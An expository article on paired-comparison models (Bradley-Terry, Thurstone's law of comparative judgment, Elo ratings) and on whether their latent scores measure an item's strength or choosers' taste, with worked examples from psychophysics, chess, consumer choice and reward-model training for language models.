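# Strength or taste: what paired-comparison scores measure in psychophysics, chess, consumer choice and reward modeling

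## The equation shared by all paired-comparison models, and what it leaves open

A paired comparison records which of two items won, was judged greater, or was chosen. Examples include a chess game with a winner, the report of a person who lifts two weights and calls the left one heavier, a shopper's choice of one beer over another, and the verdict of an annotator (a person, or a model standing in for one) on which of two chatbot answers is better. Statistical models summarize many such results by assigning each item a latent score, an unobserved number meant to explain how often the item wins.

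The best-known paired-comparison model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess tournaments in 1928, and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model for judgments of sensation in 1927. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications to journal citations, contests between chameleons, wine tasting, university rankings and the choice of fonts, as well as chess and language models. In language models, the equation is used to train a reward model, a network that assigns a single score to a response to a prompt.

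So people in very different fields compute nearly the same number. The equation leaves open whether that number describes the items or the people choosing among them.

### The model in two forms

Give each item a positive number π, its worth. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at *i*'s share of their combined worth:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

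An item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 three times in four. The other form comes from taking natural logarithms. Write *s* for the logarithm of an item's worth, and the same probability becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The log-odds that *i* beats *j* (the logarithm of the ratio of its chances of winning and losing) equal *i*'s score minus *j*'s. "Latent score" refers to *s*, and "worth" refers to π.

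Thurstone's model also uses the score difference but replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative normal curve, so the probability is Φ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ). Thurstone derived it from a theory of discriminal processes, his name for the varying inner reactions by which a person places a stimulus on a scale. The two curves have almost the same shape, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

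### One table, worked by hand

Take three items, A, B and C, and compare each pair 100 times.

| Pair | Wins for the first item | Log-odds | Wins the fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73 | 0.99 | 73 |
| B against C | 73 | 0.99 | 73 |
| A against C | 88 | 1.99 | 88 |

If C's score is set to 0, B's score must be log(73/27), or 0.99, because B beat C 73 times and lost 27 times. A beat B by the same margin, so A's score is another 0.99 higher, which gives 1.99 when rounding is left to the end. These scores were calculated without using the games between A and C. They imply a probability of σ(1.99), or 0.88, that A beats C, and A did beat C 88 times in 100.

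This agreement is a real but modest test of the model. Three items have only two independent score differences, which must fit all three rows of the table. If A had beaten C only 60 times, no set of three scores could have reproduced every row, and the model would have fit very badly if C had usually beaten A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Statistical software uses the last row too, and finds the scores that make all 300 results most probable. At those scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 161 times in all, B 100 times and C 39 times. The hand-worked scores imply 160.97 wins for A. Raising A from 1.989 to 1.991 and B from 0.9946 to 0.9954 closes the gap. The worths of A, B and C are then roughly 7.3, 2.7 and 1.

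A team's score depends on how often it wins, given whom it played, and not on its total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues construct a tournament among three teams whose worths come out at 4, 2 and 1. They then let the weakest team play six times as many matches against each of the others, with the same winning percentages as before. Its wins go up from 8 to 48, but its worth stays at 1.

Applying Thurstone's curve to the same table gives scores of about 1.23, 0.61 and 0, and implies 89 wins for A over C, where the logistic curve implies 88. With 100 comparisons, the standard error on that count is about three wins, so this evidence can't distinguish the curves, and it would take thousands of comparisons to do so.

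A, B and C could be chess players, with the table counting decisive games, or three weights, with the table counting how often people called one heavier than another. They could also be three beers in a tasting, or three answers that a chatbot gave to one question. In every case the analyst enters 73, 73 and 88 and gets 1.99, 0.99 and 0, with the same standard errors and goodness of fit. The calculation uses no facts about what the items were, who did the comparing, or why B sometimes came out ahead of A. A good fit is therefore evidence that the log-odds add up along the chain from A to B to C, which could be true of all four kinds of data. It is not evidence that the scores measure strength, heaviness, enjoyment or helpfulness.

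### Four stories that end in the same formula

It is hard to tell what the score means from the reasoning behind the formula, because the formula can be derived in many ways. Hamilton and colleagues collect some two dozen derivations, and four of them are enough to show the difficulty.

One derivation supposes that every item has a true strength, that each comparison takes a noisy reading of both items' strengths, and that the item with the higher reading wins. If the noise follows a normal curve, the result is Thurstone's model. If it follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities), the result is the Bradley–Terry model. In 1967, Thompson and Singh offered a reason why either distribution might arise. They supposed that a sensation comes from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of those stimuli, it will follow a normal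 curve; if it is their maximum, it will follow a Gumbel curve for many kinds of stimuli.

The algebra is the same whether "strength" means a true value measured with error or how much a particular person likes the item. In the second case, the noise stands for passing moods or for reasons the analyst cannot see. Economists use this interpretation in random utility models, where a person picks the option with the highest utility and the analyst treats the unobserved part of that utility as random.

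The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the equation in 1959 without assuming that items have a true strength that choices reflect with noise. His choice axiom applies to choices from sets of any size and in effect requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. With the worths from the table, a person choosing among all three items would take A about 66 times in 100, B 25 times and C 9 times. Without C, A should win 73 times in 100 against B, because 66 to 25 is the same ratio as 73 to 27, apart from rounding. Luce's axiom guarantees that worths with this property exist. An item's worth is its share of choices from the full set, multiplied by any constant.

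Bühlmann and Huber's 1963 derivation starts from a decision about what to count. It assumes that the items' win totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain all the information the results provide about the scores. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. If all three results are reversed, every item still has the same number of wins, so the original and reversed results must be equally probable. This requires the log-odds of the three results to sum to zero, and this condition is the Bradley–Terry model. (In the table above they sum to −0.003.) The justification for the premise is mainly the sporting convention that a round-robin tournament ranks its entrants by wins. The premise assumes nothing about how players perform or how choosers decide.

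The formula holds exactly in some games. If two teams score at random moments, each at its own steady rate, and the first goal decides the match, each team's chance of winning is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A team's worth is then its goals per hour, which can be measured by timing its goals. The formula also holds for a penalty shoot-out that ends as soon as one side scores and the other misses. Here each shooter's worth is the odds of converting a single penalty, which are 4 for a shooter who converts 80% of penalties and 1.5 for one who converts 60%. The first shooter will therefore beat the second about 73 times in 100.

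The first-to-score argument also applies outside sport. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to a 1960 paper by the psychologist Audley, who had in mind two possible responses racing inside one person, with the quicker one becoming the choice. The equation is the same, but the rates describe the person's inclinations rather than goals per hour.

A derivation shows that its premises are enough to produce the formula. Other premises can produce the same formula, so the derivation gives no reason to believe that its own premises are the ones that hold for a given dataset. Determining whether a score measures strength requires knowing how the comparisons came about.

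### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Paired comparisons determine only the differences between scores, because every probability in the model depends on a difference. If we add 10 to each score in the worked example, so that A, B and C have scores of 11.99, 10.99 and 10, every predicted result stays the same. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that the probabilities stay the same whether one multiplies all the worths by a constant or adds a constant to all the scores. The analyst therefore chooses a zero by convention, either by giving one item a score of 0 (as with C) or by making the scores sum to 0. A score of 0 does not mean "worthless", and scores of 1.99 for A and 0.99 for B do not mean that A is twice as good.

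Even a conventional zero only works among items that comparisons link, directly or through other items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) expresses this condition as a connected comparison graph. If two chess clubs never play each other, each has its own zero, and comparing their champions' scores is meaningless from the results alone. Items that never lose cause a related problem. If A had won all its games, its best-fitting score would be infinite.

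The unit is arbitrary too. In the account based on noisy readings, the Gumbel curve has a parameter, α, that gets larger as the noise gets smaller, and the log-odds of a win equal α times the difference in strength. The data determine only this product, so a large difference that people perceive badly and a small difference that they perceive well can produce the same data. The Bradley–Terry model sets α to 1 by convention, which means that it measures every gap in units of the noise. If a more careful group of judges halved the noise, the measured gap between the same two items would double.

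The penalty shoot-out has the same feature. If the rule changes so that a shooter must get two goals ahead to win, the 80% shooter beats the 60% shooter 88 times in 100. The score gap goes from 0.98 to 1.96, although both shooters are exactly as good as before. Units also vary by convention. A gap of 0.99 on the logistic scale is 0.61 on Thurstone's and about 173 points on the Elo scale used in chess. So score gaps from different sets of comparisons can't be compared until someone has shown that the noise was comparable.

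### The strength reading and the taste reading

B beat A 27 times in 100. What happened on those 27 occasions?

If A and B are weights and A is heavier, then the 27 judgments that B was heavier were wrong, and a balance can show this without asking anyone's opinion. The balance is an external criterion, a way to check a score without relying on the comparisons used to estimate it. If A and B are beers and the question was which one the drinker liked better, then somebody liked B better 27 times, and none of those answers was a mistake.

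Under the strength reading, a latent score estimates a property of the item itself, which comparisons reveal with error. Under the taste reading, the score summarizes how much the choosers like the item, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. Chess fits the strength reading even though nobody in a chess game is judging anything. The weaker player really did win 27 games, and the error comes from taking any one of those wins as a sign of who is stronger.

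Statisticians have long treated reports of preference and judgments about a property side by side. Agresti (1992) opens a paper on paired comparisons with wine-tasters who say which chardonnay is preferable, then turns to fashion designers who say which fabric is softer to the touch. The designers could be mistaken, at least if an instrument could measure softness. It is much harder to say how a taster could be mistaken about which wine is preferable. Agresti labels the outcome a "preference" in both cases, which does no harm when fitting the model but doesn't help in interpreting it.

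The table also doesn't show who chose which beer. Every drinker might waver and pick A on 73% of occasions, or 73 drinkers in 100 might always pick A while the other 27 always pick B. The second possibility is heterogeneity, a stable difference between people in how they value the same items. Once the analyst pools the votes, both possibilities give 73 out of 100 and a gap of 0.99. Heterogeneity would be a minor detail about how some people sense weight, but for beers it would change what the average score is good for, since the score wouldn't describe any actual drinker.

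Researchers who model preferences between chatbot answers use the vocabulary of both strength and taste. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls the two numbers in the Bradley–Terry formula "underlying quality scores". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same number as the output of a "scalar utility function". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces the score as a "latent strength" that preferences reflect with noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more guarded, saying that the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator happened to be using. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, since two reasonable annotators may disagree. The same formula is compatible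 with all of these descriptions.

### How a reward model is trained on comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt *x*, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen (*y*₊) and the other as rejected (*y*₋). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt and a response together. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

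$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big)$$

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the label that the annotator gave. If the network already scores the chosen response 0.99 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is stronger. Should 73 of 100 annotators choose the first of two responses, the gap that minimizes the average loss is 0.99, just as in the table. The main departure from the chess case, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, is that a single network supplies the scores for all prompts and responses, where the classical fit has a separate free number for each player. That is how a reward model can score a response that nobody has ever compared with anything. The arbitrary zero carries over, and there is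 now one for every prompt: adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss gives no indication of whether a response is good in absolute terms. Developers then put the score to work. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that its later responses score higher. Lambert also describes a simpler use, best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the top score.

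## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Psychophysics studies how sensations vary with the physical stimuli that cause them. In its standard experiment, a person lifts two weights and says which feels heavier. Louis Thurstone taught this material at the University of Chicago in the 1920s and found it dull. He recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he found it more interesting to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offenses was more serious. He then looked for a theory that would fit the whole table of answers, so that he could work out a few erased proportions from the rest. He published the result, the law of comparative judgment, in 1927. He used the same law for heaviness, seriousness and liking, so it is not obvious what kind of thing its scores measure.

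### From a stimulus to a choice

Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927) begins with one observer who sees the same stimulus many times, such as a handwriting specimen whose quality is being judged. Each time, some process in the observer registers how good the specimen seems. Thurstone called this the discriminal process, a deliberately neutral name, because his argument works whether the process is mental or physiological.

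The process fluctuates, so the same specimen seems a little better on some occasions than on others. The specimen's scale value, Thurstone's version of the latent score, is the position on the scale of the process that occurs most often. The discriminal dispersion, or spread, is the standard deviation of the processes around that value. Ambiguous specimens have a large spread. Thurstone's examples are beautiful but unusual handwriting and a specimen in German script, which might provoke prejudices that have little to do with the quality of the writing.

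When the observer compares two specimens, each produces a process from its own distribution, and the observer picks the specimen with the higher process on that occasion. The specimen with the lower scale value therefore sometimes wins. Thurstone assumes that even the smallest difference between the two processes decides the judgment, and he regards this as a close approximation.

If both distributions follow normal curves, the difference between the two draws follows one as well. Its average is the gap between the scale values, and specimen 1 wins whenever the difference is above zero. The experimenter never sees the draws. All that an experiment yields is the proportion of wins, and the law works backwards from this proportion to the gap:

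$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scale values, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads. The number *x*₁₂ comes from a table of the normal curve. It is 0 if specimen 1 wins half the time, 0.61 if it wins 73% of the time and 1.17 if it wins 88% of the time.

The last term, *r*, is the correlation between the two fluctuations within a single comparison. An observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast can make it negative, as when a gray patch looks darker because the one beside it looks light. If both spreads are 1, a win rate of 73% implies a gap of 0.87 when the fluctuations are uncorrelated, 0.61 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1.06 when it is −0.5.

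### Cases I to V

The full law has too many unknowns for most experiments, so Thurstone set out five cases of it in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Each case after the first adds an assumption.

| Case | What it assumes | Gap between scale values |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges every pair many times; *r* is the same for all pairs | The full law |
| II | Many observers judge every pair once; the values they perceive in each stimulus form a normal curve across the group | The full law |
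| III | In addition, *r* is zero | *x*₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | In addition, the spreads differ only slightly | 0.707 *x*₁₂ (σ₁ + σ₂) |
| V | In addition, all the spreads are equal, and their common size is the unit | 1.4142 *x*₁₂ |

Thurstone needed the simpler versions because Case I has too many unknowns for a small set of stimuli. Three stimuli give three proportions, but Case I has five unknowns: two scale values, two spreads and the correlation, after one stimulus is used to set the zero and the unit. The proportions outnumber the unknowns only when there are at least five stimuli. Cases III and IV need at least four. The earlier table for items A, B and C, with its counts of 73, 73 and 88, has enough data only for Case V.

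Under Case V, 73 wins in 100 mean a gap of 1.4142 × 0.613, or 0.87. If C is at 0, then B is at 0.87 and A is at 1.73. The previous section's scores of 0.61 and 1.23 are the same scores in a larger unit, the spread of the difference between two draws. For A against C, dividing 1.73 by 1.4142 gives 1.23, which corresponds to 89 wins in 100 in the table of the normal curve, and A actually won 88.

This near miss is very weak evidence on whether the spreads are equal. Suppose C is twice as ambiguous as A and B, with a spread of 2 instead of 1. The gap between B and C then grows from 0.87 to 1.37, even though B beat C as often as A beat B, and A's predicted wins over C fall to 84. With only 100 comparisons per pair, we cannot rule out this larger spread.

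Thurstone cared about this because the psychologist Edward Thorndike had already built scales for handwriting and children's drawings on the principle that differences people notice equally often are equal. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) describes three specimens of increasing ambiguity, A, B and C, each with 1.5 times the spread of the one before. B is one of A's spreads above A, and C is one of B's spreads above B. Judges would prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Thorndike's method is the same as Case V, and Thurstone warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

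In Thurstone's test, the experimenter chooses two stimuli as standards, compares each with all the others, and plots the *x* values for one standard against those for the other. According to Thurstone, a straight line supports the normal curve, and a slope of one supports equal spreads.

### What grams add

An experiment with weights involves three quantities: the weights in grams, their positions on the psychological scale, and how often people confuse them. Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927) that each of the psychophysical laws relates only two of these.

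Weber's law relates physical weights to how often people confuse them. If people can tell 100 grams from 110 grams three times in four, it predicts that they can tell 200 grams from 220 equally often. Fechner's law makes value on the psychological scale proportional to the logarithm of the weight. Thurstone's law relates values on the psychological scale to how often people confuse the stimuli. Because his law contains no physical quantity, Thurstone could apply it to handwriting.

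A physical measure gives the experimenter an external criterion. The experimenter can plot the fitted scale values against grams to see whether they rise with the logarithm of the weight, as Fechner's law predicts. Weighing the cylinders can also reveal a bias that every judge shares. If the cylinders differed in size and judges consistently found the larger ones lighter than they are, the judgments could still fit the law of comparative judgment perfectly, because a shared bias moves the scale values. Thurstone noted that careful experimenters keep the cylinders alike in size, color, texture, shape and even temperature.

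Few stimuli have a physical measure as convenient as grams. Thurstone asked whether an experimenter should plot the scale against diameter or area when people judge which of two circles is larger. He claimed that Fechner's law could hold for only one of them. He was mistaken, because the logarithm of a circle's area is twice the logarithm of its diameter plus a constant, so a logarithmic law that fits one also fits the other. He was still right to worry about the choice, since a scale proportional to diameter would not be proportional to area, and the judges may have had neither in mind.

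### The seriousness of crimes

For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offenses, which ranged from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offense in each pair and had to choose even if the two seemed equal. Thurstone then computed a scale value for each offense, setting vagrancy, the lowest-scoring offense, at zero. All four sex offenses scored higher than all the property offenses.

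Thurstone checked the scale by using it to predict the proportions it came from. Seduction had a scale value of 2.27 and forgery 1.56. With the spreads he estimated for each offense, these values imply that 83% of students should call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Some predictions were off by six or seven percentage points, and a few by eight or nine. Thurstone considered this as close as could be expected with 266 students. That seems generous, since the standard error of a single proportion in a group this large is at most about three points. But the scale condensed 171 proportions into a few dozen numbers without large errors.

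The scale and the direct vote disagreed on one pair of offenses. When students compared homicide with rape, 56% called homicide worse, but rape came out slightly higher on the scale because of how students judged each against the other 17 offenses. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the disagreement.

Thurstone defined seriousness as seriousness in the judgment of the students, and accepted that their ranking might be "quite wrong" by an objective standard, such as the consequences of each crime. Such standards are harder to agree on than a reading in grams, but someone who chose one could compare the scale with it, which Thurstone decided not to do. His scale measures what a few hundred students thought in the 1920s, whether or not there is a fact about which crimes are worse.

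### Three ways of scaling handwriting

In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930), the psychologist Kate Hevner, working under Thurstone's supervision, asked whether a scale of excellence depends on how judges report their opinions. For the study, 370 students judged 20 specimens of the phrase "A very good explanation" in three ways. They chose the better specimen in each of the 190 pairs. They also ranked the 20 from best to worst, and Hevner converted each ranking into the 190 choices it implied. Finally, they sorted 72 specimens, including the 20, into eleven piles from best to worst, and Hevner took each specimen's median position.

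She applied Case V to the paired choices and to the rankings. The two sets of scale values fell close to a straight line with a slope of 1.18, so the relative sizes of the gaps were similar but the units differed. She got a curve when she plotted the values from the piles against either of the other sets, which means that sorting the same handwriting into piles produced a scale with different spacing.

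Hevner wanted to know which method came closest to the "true values". She preferred the two that used Thurstone's law, though she left the final verdict open. Part of her case was that the two agreed with each other, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people supplied both sets of data and she processed both with the same equation. She also cited internal consistency: the scale values predicted the proportions with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for the paired choices and 1.2 for the rankings. Rankings may have an advantage on this test, since a person who ranks 20 specimens cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a person judging separate pairs can. Hevner had no such test for the piles, where the distributions were also lopsided at both ends because a specimen can't go beyond the last pile.

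Hevner told the judges to consider neatness, an even slant, and uniform stems and ovals, and to disregard the "character" of the writing and any personal associations. Narrowing the question brought her close to having an external criterion for part of what she asked, since someone could measure the evenness of a slant with a protractor. But she compared the scales only with one another and with the choices that produced them. Examiners who now mark essays by comparing them in pairs must also decide how much to tell the judges.

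### Whether the scale measures a real magnitude

Thurstone's scale values can easily be read as estimates of a real but hidden quantity, because the model has a central value with noise around it and some of his wording encourages this interpretation. *Psychophysical Analysis* calls the average difference between two stimuli the "true" scale distance and describes some judgments as incorrect. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) introduces the law as a statement about the probability of "correct discrimination", even though the students in the experiment were saying whom they would rather associate with.

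Thurstone argued in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the law of comparative judgment can have no objective criterion for whether a judgment is correct, because it makes no use of physical magnitudes. The proportions that go into it are "merely proportions of similar judgments". This holds even for lifted weights, where a balance could show independently which weight is heavier.

Thurstone also denied that the scale measures an amount of something in the mind. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), he wrote that a perceived quality is not itself a magnitude. It has no parts, and it is not two or three times as strong or beautiful as another. Distances on the scale come only from frequencies. Two qualities are close together if one stimulus often produces either of them, and far apart if a stimulus that usually produces the first almost never produces the second. Thurstone did not mind whether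 the qualities were really spaced out, "so long as they behave as though they were".

A scale like this could still be wrong, as Thurstone explained. A single stimulus produces various processes in the observer, and a psychologist can always make their distribution normal by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. For that stimulus, the normal curve is therefore part of the scale's definition and is not evidence about the observer. But the same adjustments must also produce normal curves for all the other stimuli, and they may not. When the psychologist calculates the distance between A and B from observed proportions, the result should be the same whichever third stimulus is used. Thurstone reported that a simpler rule, which made distances inversely proportional to frequencies, failed this test, and that rectangular distributions led to "gross discrepancies" between predicted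 and observed proportions.

A scale that passes the test reflects a real regularity in how people discriminate between the stimuli, and it can be used to predict their judgments of pairs they have not compared. Excellence does not have to exist as a quantity in the handwriting or in the observer's mind for this to work. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct", and he meant this of weights as much as of handwriting.

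The test is less decisive than Thurstone hoped, because in most experiments the logistic curve would pass about as well as the normal one. He believed that only one shape of distribution could give consistent results. The test also cannot detect any bias that the judges share, as with the cylinders of different sizes.

Thurstone's scale fits neither the strength reading nor the taste reading exactly. Under the model, an observer who usually finds specimen A better than B can pick B by error, but the usual judgment itself can't be wrong. Thurstone later firmly favored the taste reading for some stimuli. In *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture with the same title as his later collection, he argued that an aesthetic object has no absolute value because its value depends entirely on what goes on in the mind of the person looking at it. He added that economists faced exactly the same problem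 in measuring utility, and the economist Jacob Marschak came to interpret the scale as a measure of utility.

### One observer and many

In Case I, the spread of a stimulus is how much one person's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. In Case II, the same symbol also covers differences between people, and the pooled proportions cannot separate these two sources of variation.

In the crime study, Thurstone called the step from one observer to many "a weak point in the argument". He thought it probably safe to assume that a group's impressions of weights form a normal curve. He was less certain about handwriting, but he accepted the assumption for practical purposes provided that the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens.

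In his study of nationality preferences, Thurstone deliberately tested this assumption by keeping the group as mixed in religion and family origin as he found it. He asked 239 undergraduates which they would rather associate with in each of 210 pairs drawn from a list of 21 nationalities and races. Case V still predicted the proportions choosing each option to within three percentage points on average, while the proportions for 21 repeated pairs differed by about two points between presentations. The predictions were least accurate for Jews, with an average error of six points. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the others, so Thurstone suspected that attitudes had a very wide distribution, or even one with two peaks. If there were two peaks, the average would describe a degree of liking that few students had.

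Thurstone considered the overall fit a success for the law, and the law did summarize the group's choices well. But he had chosen the group for the differences among its members, so the result also shows that a good fit reveals little about heterogeneity.

Thurstone was clear that these scores described the students, and that another group would have produced a different ranking. He suggested using the range of the scores, which was almost six units here, to measure a group's tolerance. People with weaker national preferences would split more evenly over each pair, so the scores would be closer together.

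To build a scale for attitude statements, judges compare or sort the statements by how strongly each one favors or opposes something, such as pacifism. The judges' own views should not affect the result, since a pacifist and a militarist can agree about which of two sentences is more pacifist. *Commentary on Rice's "Statistical Studies of Social Attitudes and Public Opinion"* describes a test in which three groups separately sorted the same hundred statements and produced practically identical scales. The commentary takes this as a sign that such a scale reflects more than the attitudes of the people who sort the statements. Such agreement, which we would not expect for the nationality scores, is some evidence that the scores describe the statements rather than the judges, although groups can also agree because they share a misreading.

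Thurstone's mathematics is the same whether a score describes the people judging or the object being judged. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone (1929) wrote that measuring people's attitude toward an object and measuring the object's psychological value are identical operations, "two faces of the same thing". Which of the two the score describes depends on the user's purpose.

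The average is not enough, however, to predict what a group will choose. Thurstone imagined an election between three candidates who are equally popular on average. Voters either adore or detest the first and feel mildly about the other two. The first candidate should get about half the votes, because nearly everyone who adores him will vote for him, and the other two should get about a quarter each. Yet any two candidates would tie in a straight contest, so all three have the same scale value. Luce's choice axiom, which derives the Bradley–Terry model from stable odds, would give each a third.

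Late in his career, Thurstone stopped assuming that a group's feelings are normally distributed. In the introduction to his collected papers, he wrote that one can hardly expect this for artichokes or oysters, since the distribution depends on who is in the group. His new method assumed only that one person's repeated judgments vary normally around that person's own value, and it built the scale from records of how consistent each person's judgments were. The distribution of liking across a population can then be measured, and it may be normal, skewed or have two peaks.

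## Chess ratings and what makes them measures of strength

A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw without a judge deciding the result. Chess federations turn these results into ratings with nearly the same equation that Thurstone used for handwriting and nationalities, and few people object when the federations call a player's rating a measure of strength. The justification for that name comes mostly from facts about chess and little from the equation.

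### Ranking players who met different opponents

In the 1920s, chess tournaments usually had every player meet every other the same number of times. Organizers ranked the players by points, counting a draw as half a win for each side. In his 1928 paper, translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), Zermelo accepted that this method works well for a complete tournament, but wrote that it "fails completely" for one that breaks off early, when some players have played more games than others.

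Totals can also mislead when two players have played the same number of games but against different opponents. Suppose A scored 5 points in ten games against C, and B scored 7 points in ten games against D. B has more points, but C has beaten D in 8 games out of 10, so A faced the harder opponent.

Zermelo gave each player a positive number for strength, the worth π of the Bradley–Terry model, and chose the numbers that make all the results together most probable. If D's worth is 1, C's is 4, because C beat D by 8 to 2. A scored evenly against C, so A's worth is also 4. B's is 2.33, because B beat D by 7 to 3. A should therefore beat B about 63 times in 100, even though A has fewer points.

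*Introductory note to 1928*, by the statistician Mark Glickman, describes the rest of Zermelo's method. Zermelo showed how to split a tournament into groups when some players have won every game against the others, because the results then set no upper limit on the gap in strength between the two groups. He also proved that in a complete tournament that needs no such splitting, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their points. His example was the New York tournament of 1924, won by the former world champion Emanuel Lasker. Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before.

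### Elo's model and the update rule

Zermelo's method requires all the results at once, but a chess federation needs to update each member's rating after every event. In 1959 the US Chess Federation asked Arpad Elo, a physicist and strong amateur player, to improve its rating system. ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* (2003) reports that a player could win every game in a tournament under the old system and still lose points. The federation adopted Elo's system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. Elo did not cite Zermelo's paper, as Glickman notes, and may never have seen it.

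Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, starts from the observation that players have good days and bad days. He defines a performance as all the judgments, decisions and actions of a player during one game. Nobody can measure it directly, but Elo assumes that a player's performances follow a normal curve around an average, which the rating estimates. He sets the standard deviation at 200 points for everyone. This is Thurstone's Case V, with performances in place of discriminal processes. The difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 283 points, so a player rated 200 points higher should score 76% of the points.

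Many federations and websites now use the logistic curve, which gives almost the same figures. If *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the ratings of players A and B, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A player rated 1600 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76, against one rated 1400. The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Over 100 games, a score of 0.76 per game could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, and the rating does not distinguish between them.

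After the game, the federation compares the expected score with the actual score *S*, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

*K* sets how far one game can move a rating. FIDE uses 20 for most established players below 2400. With this value, a favorite rated 1600 who loses to a player rated 1400 drops by 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, to 1585, and the opponent rises to 1415. A win would have raised the favorite's rating by only about 5 points, and a draw would have lowered it by about 5. If the favorite's true expected score is 0.76, the gains and losses cancel on average. If the true expected score is higher, the rating tends to climb until the forecasts match the results.

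Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that this rule is a form of gradient descent. Each game moves the two ratings a small step in the direction that reduces the logarithmic loss on that game. Developers use the same loss to train reward models.

Elo points are log-odds in a different unit. A gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so one point equals ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576, in log-odds. The 200-point gap in the example is therefore a log-odds difference of 1.15.

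Chess ratings are less precise than they look. Elo calculates that a rating based on 5 games has a standard deviation of about 127 points. The standard deviation falls to 52 points after 30 games, his minimum for an established rating, and to 28 after 100.

### Why chess results support the strength reading

The rules of chess decide who won, regardless of who was watching or how beautifully the loser played. Leaderboards that rate chatbots by users' votes borrow Elo's scale but have no such rules for deciding a winner.

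The rules also determine what kind of strength the rating measures. Winning takes calculation, memory, stamina and good use of the clock, and how much each matters depends on the rules and the time limit. Their relative importance differs between one-minute and five-hour games, so websites keep separate ratings for different speeds.

A player's good and bad days can be averaged out over many games. Thurstone's pooled data could hide differences of opinion among choosers, but this isn't a problem in chess because there are no choosers. The variation comes from the two players and from luck.

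Opponents must overlap as well, so that results link people who have never met, as C and D linked A and B.

Ratings also predict the results of future games. Elo thought accurate prediction was the only valid test of a rating system, and he dismissed the more popular test of whether the list agreed with what chess players already believed. Accurate predictions show that a rating measures something stable, but they don't establish that it measures strength, since a beer's score could also predict what drinkers will choose next month. Chess ratings measure an ability because they predict winning, which the rules define without reference to anyone's preferences.

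### How well ratings predict

Elo's most famous examples are weak evidence that ratings predict results. Before the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer's rating was 125 points above Boris Spassky's, which implied that he would score 13.4 points in the 20 games they played. He scored 12.5. When Anatoly Karpov played Viktor Korchnoi in 1974, his 70-point advantage implied 14.4 points from 24 games, and he also scored 12.5. Both results fall within one standard deviation of the forecast, as Elo says, but that is easy to achieve in so short a match. A prediction of a 12–12 tie, made without the ratings, would have been closer to Karpov's score.

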